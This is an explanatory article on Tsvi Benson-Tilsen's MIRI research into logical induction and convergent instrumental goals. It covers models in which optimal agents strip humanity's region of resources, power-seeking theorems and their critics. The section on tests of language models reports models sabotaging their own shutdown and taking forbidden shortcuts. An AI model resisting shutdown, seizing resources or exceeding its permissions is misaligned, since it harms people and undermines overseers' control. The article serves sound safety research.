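# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's early research with MIRI: convergent instrumental goals and logical induction

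## Benson-Tilsen's work with MIRI from 2014 to 2017

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen researches the theory of rational agents. In 2014 he began working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. He was first a visitor and research associate, and became a full-time researcher in June 2017. By then he had written or co-written five papers. The two best known are "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", which presents a mathematical model of why agents with very different goals would all gather resources, and "Logical Induction", which presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

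Both papers are part of what MIRI called agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of good reasoning and decision-making for artificial agents, as groundwork for making those agents safe.

### MIRI's research programme

MIRI said it had aimed since early 2013 to help create a field devoted to the technical problem of getting good outcomes from future AI systems with very general abilities. It set out its plan on 23 December 2014 in a document that *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) introduced as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The document was later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), and most people cite it by that title. It starts from a worry that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had raised in 2008. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources,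 so a system much smarter than people would, by default, have reason to take resources that people are using and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

The agenda covers three questions: how designers can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they set for it, how they can formally specify good goals, and how they can make sure the agent helps them fix its design, since early versions will contain mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought the first question offered the most problems that researchers could already work on. They split it into four topics: how an agent models a world it is part of, how it makes decisions, how it reasons about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself.

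Soares and Fallenstein argued for doing theory first, before such a system was in sight, partly because of a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm set the task of making an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution. Soares and Fallenstein took this to show that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a powerful search process will behave in the real world, and that designers also need to understand why the system should behave well.

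Their example of such understanding was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal solution using trees of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work without the idea of the tree. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable understanding of general intelligence. They acknowledged that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can cost lives.

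MIRI's approach to research explains why Benson-Tilsen's papers put little emphasis on whether anyone could run their algorithms, which can puzzle newcomers. In an online Q&A in October 2016, MIRI (2016) described its typical problem as "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" and treated the computing power required as secondary.

### Utility functions and logical uncertainty

Decision theorists usually describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If the function counts only paperclips, a world with a thousand paperclips scores 1,000, whatever else it contains. A maximising agent picks a course of action whose outcome scores highest among those it can achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, write this as A := argmax U(a), where a ranges over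 every feasible sequence of actions. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it maximises expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

The definition requires the agent to know what each course of action would lead to. A real agent falls short of this, partly because it lacks information about the world and partly because it hasn't worked out everything it could, in principle, by thinking longer.

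Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi at position 10^100, but the definition of pi fixes that digit, and a reasoner with enough time could find it without making any observations.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic. Every statement implies every theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so anyone who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same laws force its probability down to 0. Either way, they rule out 10%, the sensible answer for someone who has not done the computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen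 and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument about a much earlier digit, the 87,653rd, and traces awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

The gap mattered to MIRI because an agent faces it constantly. Soares and Fallenstein point out that whenever an agent predicts what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do, it is guessing at the consequences of things it already knows.

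### "UDT with Known Search Order" (2014)

MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists Benson-Tilsen among the researchers who came to Berkeley that year for a few days or weeks. By the end of October he was a research associate and had written a technical report on decision theory.

UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an idea of Wei Dai's. Under most decision theories, an agent takes its observations into account and then chooses the best action. An updateless agent follows the overall rule, from possible observations to actions, that would have the best results. In an example from the agenda where this difference matters, a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so leads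 to defection. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so a program that chooses the rule for both of them cooperates.

The report concerns a variant in which the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the utility is u" and takes the action with the highest u. This agent can make the wrong choice even when its logic is valid. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the first thing it proves about the $10 bill is "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. This makes the theorem true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after it.

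One way to avoid this problem is "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it immediately takes the action. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove something that the agent would then make false. The misleading theorem, combined with the correct theorem "if I take the $10, I get $10", would prove that the agent never takes the $10, so the misleading theorem cannot be proved either.

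According to the abstract in *New report*, MIRI's announcement of 30 October 2014, Benson-Tilsen contributed an algorithm that predicts how such agents behave in a predictable universe if they search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. It follows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for agents of this class.

Benson-Tilsen soon found a better argument for the report's result while writing an online post about it, and declared the report obsolete in the post's opening lines. The new argument does not need the known search order. Instead, it gives the agent an oracle, an idealised device that indicates whether a given statement "if I take a, the utility is u" has a proof.

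Suppose an agent does something else whenever it learns of a proof that it will not take action a. Then if such a proof exists, the agent does not take a, and the proof system can establish this implication from the agent's code. Löb's theorem, a standard result in logic, says that a system which proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So the system proves that the agent does not take a, and therefore the agent does not take it. This argument does not depend on the reward for a, so one can build a simple universe in which a carries a large reward and the agent misses it.

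The full theorem covers agents that halt regardless of the oracle's answers, in universes where the proof system can derive the outcome of each action. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that the second condition rules out universes with several agents, which he considered the most interesting kind. This is a serious restriction because it excludes the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

### The Benford test

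Benson-Tilsen next worked on logical uncertainty, joining a project already under way. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at UCLA, had proposed a test for reasoners in August 2014 or soon after, and by March 2015 he had found an algorithm that passed it. The test is named after Benford's law, under which the leading digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The leading digit is therefore 1 with frequency log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow the law.

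*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies Benford's law to a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first term is 3³ = 27. The second is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. About 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1, and someone betting on whether this one does can do no better than use that figure as the probability.

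A program passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" converge to log₁₀(2) as n grows, while it stays within a set time limit. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Garrabrant explains that the test needs an infinite sequence because a machine that searches through all proofs will eventually settle any single provable question, so it would look good without any skill at guessing. The questions therefore have to get harder as the machine gets more time.

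A program could pass this test simply by having the number 0.30103 written into it, so the paper defines a general version for any sequence of statements whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. A sequence counts as an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if it meets a condition for every program W that selects statements from it within the time limit. Among the first m statements W selects, the share that are true must never differ from p by more than c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m, where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. Real coin tosses would stay within that margin. The condition means that no fast program can find a part of the sequence where another probability would be a better guess than p. A program passes the general test if its probabilities converge to p on every such pattern.

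The paper's algorithm does this by looking for the right reference class. Given a statement, it tries out candidate probabilities P. It tests each P against every short program Y that picks out a class containing the statement. For each Y, it looks for a second class X, also containing the statement, that gives P the lowest penalty. The penalty is higher if X takes many bits to describe, or if P is far from the observed frequency of truth among the statements that lie in both classes and that the algorithm has had time to settle. The algorithm outputs the P whose highest penalty across all Y is lowest. If the statement belongs to an irreducible pattern, using that pattern as X keeps the penalty low for values of P near p. Using it as Y makes the penalty for every other value grow as evidence builds up, so the output must approach p.

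The theorem leaves two gaps. The first is that nobody has proved that the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern, so the algorithm passes the original test only if that conjecture holds. The second, which had more consequences, is that Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make the probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability in the limit of unlimited thinking time. Earlier methods could do this but were bad at this kind of statistical guessing. Garrabrant and colleagues named combining the two abilities as the important next step.

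The version that MIRI released in September 2015 had six authors, not including Benson-Tilsen. He is listed as an author on the version for AGI-16, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in New York in July 2016. There seems to be no record of what he contributed between the two versions.

### The two main papers and the question of credit

In November 2015, between those two versions, MIRI announced "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", which Benson-Tilsen presented with Soares as a poster at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. In *New paper*, MIRI calls him an associate and a PhD candidate at UC Berkeley, and says that he wrote the paper "with contributions from" Soares, by then MIRI's executive director. In the acknowledgements, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the core idea of the formal model to Benya Fallenstein, co-author of the agenda.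 It is unclear how Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided the work on the theorems.

"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, followed on 12 September 2016. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares credits Garrabrant with the main idea. MIRI calls Garrabrant the "primary author" in its staff list, *Our Team*, and says that Benson-Tilsen "collaborated on" the work.

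Garrabrant gives the fullest account in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In February 2016, he realized that the Benford test and good behaviour in the limit were both special cases of the condition that a gambler with finite starting wealth cannot win unlimited amounts by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. Taylor pointed out that continuity would help, and the same day the two of them showed that a reasoner could meet the condition against gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the probabilities. Cleaning up the theory took another six months. Garrabrant mentions Abram Demski and Fallenstein for earlier steps, but not Benson-Tilsen.

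It isn't clear from any of these accounts which parts of "Logical Induction" were Benson-Tilsen's. The order of names doesn't show this either, because everyone after Garrabrant is listed alphabetically, as on the Benford paper. "Logical Induction" has about fifty pages of appendices, most of them proofs, so plenty of work remained after February. He may well have contributed to the appendices, but that is a guess.

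A shorter version by the same five authors, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in July 2017 at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. It gives an overview of the framework, and the proofs are in the long paper. Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI's staff in June 2017, on leave from his doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley, to work on logical uncertainty, decision theory and what MIRI called the foundations of rational agency.

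## Convergent instrumental goals: the model, the theorems and the objections

Before "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", people had argued only informally that very different agents would all gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro described several "drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". They include gathering resources, self-preservation and keeping the same goal. For example, a paperclip-maximising system has reason to stop anyone from destroying it or changing its goal, because either would lead to fewer paperclips.

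In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These are the convergent instrumental goals of the paper's title.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares name several people who doubted this. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar case in 2007. The physicist Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Others held that nobody can predict anything about a superintelligent system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer this last objection with an example from chess. Someone playing a much stronger program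 cannot predict its next move but can predict who will win. To address the arguments about trade and abundance, they built a model in which an agent can trade with a region, strip it of resources or ignore it.

### The model

The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action the agent takes there.

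The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it allocates some of them to regions and keeps the rest. The allocation determines which actions are available in a region, and the chosen action may use up those resources, return them or add new ones. Doing nothing is always possible and uses no resources. The next pool consists of what the agent kept plus what the regions give back. Resources can be energy or matter, but also machines and techniques. To represent space travel, for example, a modeller can make actions in distant regions ineffective until the agent has used certain resources.

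The agent's utility function is a sum over regions, U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ), and depends only on the final state. The agent chooses a feasible plan that maximises this total. A plan is feasible if the agent has the resources for each step when it needs them.

Let h be the region where people live. The agent is indifferent to h if Uₕ is the same for every state of h. It then acts there only as a means to something elsewhere. A non-null action in h yields some resource beyond those the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for h that may need resources to start but never uses them up, and that gains some more. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the other plan leaves spare.

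Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return at least what went into it. Solar panels therefore qualify only if the modeller treats building them and recovering the energy as one step.

### The theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to h. If some optimal plan has a compatible cheap lunch in h, then some optimal plan includes a non-null action in h. Suppose the cheap lunch is added to an optimal plan that gains nothing from h. The lunch uses only spare resources and returns them all, so the rest of the plan goes ahead as before. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent is indifferent to the state of h, so the new plan is also optimal. This result is weak because the agent might equally well choose the original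 plan.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent does not have that choice. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can reach outside h without any resources from h. Suppose a plan b for the other regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in h supplies the extra resources b needs in time. Then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in h. This is because a plan that gains no resources from h scores at most u outside it, while b together with the cheap lunch scores more. Since h itself adds the same constant to both totals, the first plan cannot be optimal.

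Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does value the state of h. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that Uₕ can take. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal plan again includes a non-null action in h, because the agent can lose at most Δ by spoiling h and gains more than that elsewhere.

### A worked example in the Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a useless X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

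Suppose there are two regions of four bits and the agent starts with no energy. Region g holds 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1. Region h holds 1111, and each 1 there is worth w. The agent can leave h alone, burn two bits of g and use the energy to flip the other two. It can instead burn all of h, which gives it enough energy to flip all four bits of g. Or it can burn two bits of h and one of g to flip the remaining three bits of g.

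| Bits of h burned | Value in g | Value in h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4w | 2 + 4w |
| 2 | 3 | 2w | 3 + 2w |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Burning one bit of h never helps more than burning none, and burning three never helps more than burning two. With w = 0, the agent is indifferent to h and burns all of it, because 4 is greater than 2. Theorem 3 guarantees interference when 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, when w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the agent leaves h alone.

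It does so only because h already looks the way the agent values most. Suppose h starts as 1010, its inhabitants want to keep it that way, and w = 5. The agent's best plan is now to burn three bits of g, spend two units of energy turning h into 1111, and use the third to flip the last bit of g, for a total of 21. Leaving h as it was would give at most 12. The agent interferes because the pattern it values in h is different from the one the inhabitants value.

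Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that, whatever its values, this agent "does not leave region h alone", but the 1111 case is an exception. For an agent that values h, they prove that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in h.

### Testing the premises

The formal result is about rows of bits, and applying it to AI takes further argument. A commenter on an online *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* objected to the idea that anyone had proved the instrumental convergence thesis, because it is not a mathematical statement. The commenter said that one can only build toy models in which something like it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter expected the thesis to do well on both counts.

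One premise is that the agent knows what every plan would lead to and always finds the best one, which no real program can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot show when a limited system would start behaving this way, and they wanted a version for bounded agents. They argue that a powerful system that roughly maximises utility would probably strip a region of its resources too, if it could work out how. This is plausible for a system that comes close to maximising utility, but less so for one that mostly follows learned habits and rarely compares plans.

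The regions are also independent, so events in h affect the rest of the universe only through the agent's resources, and h cannot touch resources the agent keeps back. The inhabitants of h therefore can't retaliate elsewhere. Because utility depends only on final states, the agent also can't value having obtained its resources honestly, unless the final state of some region records how it got them.

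In the model, extra resources never hurt, because the agent can leave them unused. Real resources need storage and protection, and collecting them may alarm rivals. The agent in the Bit Universe can also always add more steps before it stops, whereas an agent with limited time might ignore a cheap lunch that took too long.

The theorems' connection to the real world depends most on the premise that h offers an action that yields more resources than it consumes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defend this premise with figures for the Earth's surface: each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Against Tipler, who points to larger supplies elsewhere, they argue that an agent that can use more energy will take both, unless stripping the Earth consumes more than it yields.

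This answer depends on the agent having a use for more resources. If the agent in the worked example started with four units of energy, it could turn all of g into 1s without h. Then u would be 4, no plan could improve on it, and Theorem 2 would not apply. Tipler's conclusion can therefore hold for an agent that can fully achieve its goal with resources from elsewhere, but it fails for an agent whose goal always leaves room for improvement.

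Trade fits the model more easily. Buying something from the people in h yields a new resource, so it counts as a non-null action, and an agent that only trades can satisfy Theorem 2. Whether an agent trades or plunders depends on which yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser's argument holds for machines not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they expect a machine with a decisive advantage to take what it wants by force if that yields more.

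So the theorems don't show that the agent harms anyone. They guarantee at least one action in h that yields resources, but don't determine what condition the agent leaves the region in. To argue that harm is likely, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and that a maximiser pushes the world into extreme states which are unlikely to suit people. They cite earlier work for the claim about human preferences rather than deriving it from the model.

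Self-preservation has even less support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful systems will probably have incentives to preserve themselves, but none of the theorems is about survival. The agent stands outside the regions, and nothing in them can destroy it. A modeller could add a rule that the agent loses all effective actions when some region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this captures death "only crudely". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a further difficulty for the informal argument, because even if staying switched on helps with some of an agent's goals, whether the agent will try to stay on depends on its other goals and how much weight they have.

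### From one goal to most goals

Theorem 2 applies to one given utility function at a time. To apply it, one has to check that resources from h would raise that particular agent's total utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but their model includes no measure of how many agents have this incentive.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave a way to count the reward functions for which a choice is optimal. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward for each state it visits. In their main example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right that offers more options. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If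 relabelling the states can turn the options on the left into some of the options on the right, then each shuffle that favours the left has a counterpart that favours the right, so going right is optimal at least as often as going left. By similar reasoning, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffles when the agent maximises its average reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three quarters for the same example.

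Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in s, and V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent can't leave it. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

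These theorems cover most goals, but they are about keeping options open. Resources no longer appear in the model, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate them at others' expense. The counting argument also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same argument, most agents would go to Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, the number of states no longer supports a prediction about shutdown either.

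### Thorstad's objections to the 2016 model

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents pursue it, and that many agents pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. The case for existential risk depends on the third. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

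He finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would probably agree, since they expected their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still a useful reply to someone who thinks indifference is safe.

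The case of agents that do value the human region matters more. Thorstad points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from designers, who could make the weight on h large. The worked example partly supports him. If the designers aimed for w = 1 and got 0.9, the agent would still leave 1111 alone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) similarly argues that a real system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but not dangerous for that reason alone.

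However, the safe threshold depends on what the agent could gain elsewhere. If each 1 in g is worth v, the agent burns h whenever w is below v/2. In the 1010 case, a large weight on the wrong feature gives the agent a stronger reason to interfere. Designers would need to choose both the right feature and the right weight for it.

Thorstad also suggests technical fixes, including bounded utility functions, risk aversion, and moral rules that limit what the agent may do. Every set in the 2016 model is finite, so utility is already bounded and the theorems still hold, which means a bound alone is not enough. Risk aversion makes no difference in a model without uncertainty. Moral rules could work if designers knew how to make a system follow them. But such a system would no longer simply maximise utility over final states, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves recommend either avoiding maximisers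 or giving them goals that include the right incentives towards people.

The real disagreement is about how hard such a system is to build. Thorstad notes that language models already reproduce many human moral judgments. One reply is that a system can know what people consider wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad accepts this, but wants an argument that the system's motivations will be bad enough to lead to catastrophe. The 2016 theorems don't provide one, because they take the agent's utility function as given.

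### Tarsney's partial defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, but in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) he objects that a model with separate regions and particular rules for resources can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. He uses general decision trees instead, and measures power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are drawn at random without favouring any outcome.

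Such an agent is more likely to choose one branch of the tree over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. This is the 2016 paper's central idea, that extra options never hurt, but without the regions. Tarsney argues that the idea applies fairly well to survival, since a destroyed agent has only one option left. He considers the link to resources looser, because it assumes that resources help with every possible end.

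Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will probably do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first branch, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of about 11%.

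In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that agents with randomly chosen desires have only certain biases, such as leaving less to chance and preserving their current desires. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any goal. Even then, one agent's power need not reduce another's, since conflict requires agents that want different things and will not give way. In his example, friends ordering pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order.

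### Tests on language models

Researchers have looked for instrumental behaviour in language models. A 2025 experiment found that models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models realistic computing tasks with a tempting shortcut, usually a forbidden one, and the models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the number from 4 to 37 in 210 runs, and models took a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless, which suggests that usefulness is part of the cause. Such tests can't confirm or refute a theorem about ideal agents, but they can help show how closely real systems resemble those agents. They are weaker evidence for convergence, because the models were completing assigned tasks and convergence would require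 the same behaviour across many different final goals.

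## Logical induction: the criterion, the algorithm and its limits

The agent in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" knows what every plan would lead to. "Logical Induction" is about reasoners that have not had time to work out all the consequences of what they know. The laws of probability do not allow for such reasoners, as the example of a distant digit of pi showed.

One repair, of the kind the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967, is to apply the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when a reasoner needs them.

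They began instead with a standard argument for the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner's probabilities are prices at which it will buy or sell bets. If the prices break the laws, a bookmaker can assemble a "Dutch book", a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, this standard is too strict, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Anyone who has computed the digit of pi can take money from someone who prices "it is a 7" at 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers with limited computing time, and require only that none of them can keep winning forever.

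### The criterion

On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices.

A deductive process produces a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list Dₙ for day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

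A trader has a strategy for each day, which turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. The criterion covers traders whose strategy for day n can be written out by a program in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit rises each day, but it is still too short for computing digits of pi whose positions grow much faster than the limit does.

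Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If a proof appears on day t, the trader has less than t/2 dollars at risk before then. Each share it buys from then on costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1, so the reasoner loses 50 cents a day without end.

This trader exploits the prices because its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. Formally, a trader's holdings have a value in each "world", a way of labelling every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

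Valuing holdings this way lets a trader profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### A sentence about its own price

The reasoner has to take account of the traders' orders when it sets the day's prices, but those orders depend on the prices. This circularity causes trouble for a sentence χ that means "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1; otherwise, χ is false and they are worth nothing. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will profit at any price the reasoner picks.

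For this reason, traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. At a price of p dollars, for example, a trader might buy 100 × (0.5 − p) shares, where a negative number means selling. It would buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 and do nothing at 50. If a continuous order for a single sentence is positive at one price and negative at another, it must be zero at some price in between, and the price can settle there. In practice, traders can therefore respond to prices with only limited precision.

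A logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, converge to 50 cents. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, the prices converge to 80 cents. The prices end up so close to the threshold that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which side they are on.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one from three subroutines. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which that trader cannot gain. To show that such prices exist, they define an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, by the number of shares traded, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a box of possible prices to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem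 it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit.

MarketMaker finds a close approximation by trying lists of fractional prices one after another. It stops when the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The gains over all days therefore total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

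This defeats one trader, but there are infinitely many polynomial-time traders. The algorithm must combine them into a single trader without letting one trader's losses cancel another's gains. The second subroutine, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It leaves the orders unchanged if the trader would never have lost that much.

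The third subroutine, TradingFirm, adds up all the budgeted traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when its time is up. The combined trader is

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · (trader k with a budget of b dollars),

where k and b run over all positive whole numbers. Every budget appears because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk. Trader k joins only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.

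The weights limit the combined trader's losses to Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 2 dollars. If trader k could exploit the prices with a budget of b, the combined trader's gains would be at least 2^(−k−b) times trader k's, minus $2, so they would also grow without limit. But each day the algorithm gives the combined trader's strategy to MarketMaker and publishes the resulting prices, so the combined trader gains less than a dollar in total. Therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices.

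### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs about logical inductors work by showing that a trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property. Provability induction is the clearest example. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general, and φₙ is the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is quick to write down, and running the program proves it, but the run might take far longer than n days. By the theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) nevertheless converges to 1.

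To see why, suppose that Pₙ(φₙ) falls below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed ε > 0. A trader can buy one share on such a day, hold it until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then wait for the next such day. It never has more than a dollar at risk and gains more than ε each time, so it exploits the prices. In the full proof, the trader's threshold is gradual, to satisfy the continuity rule, and the trader has a quick way to check which sentences have been proved.

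Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones before checking them.

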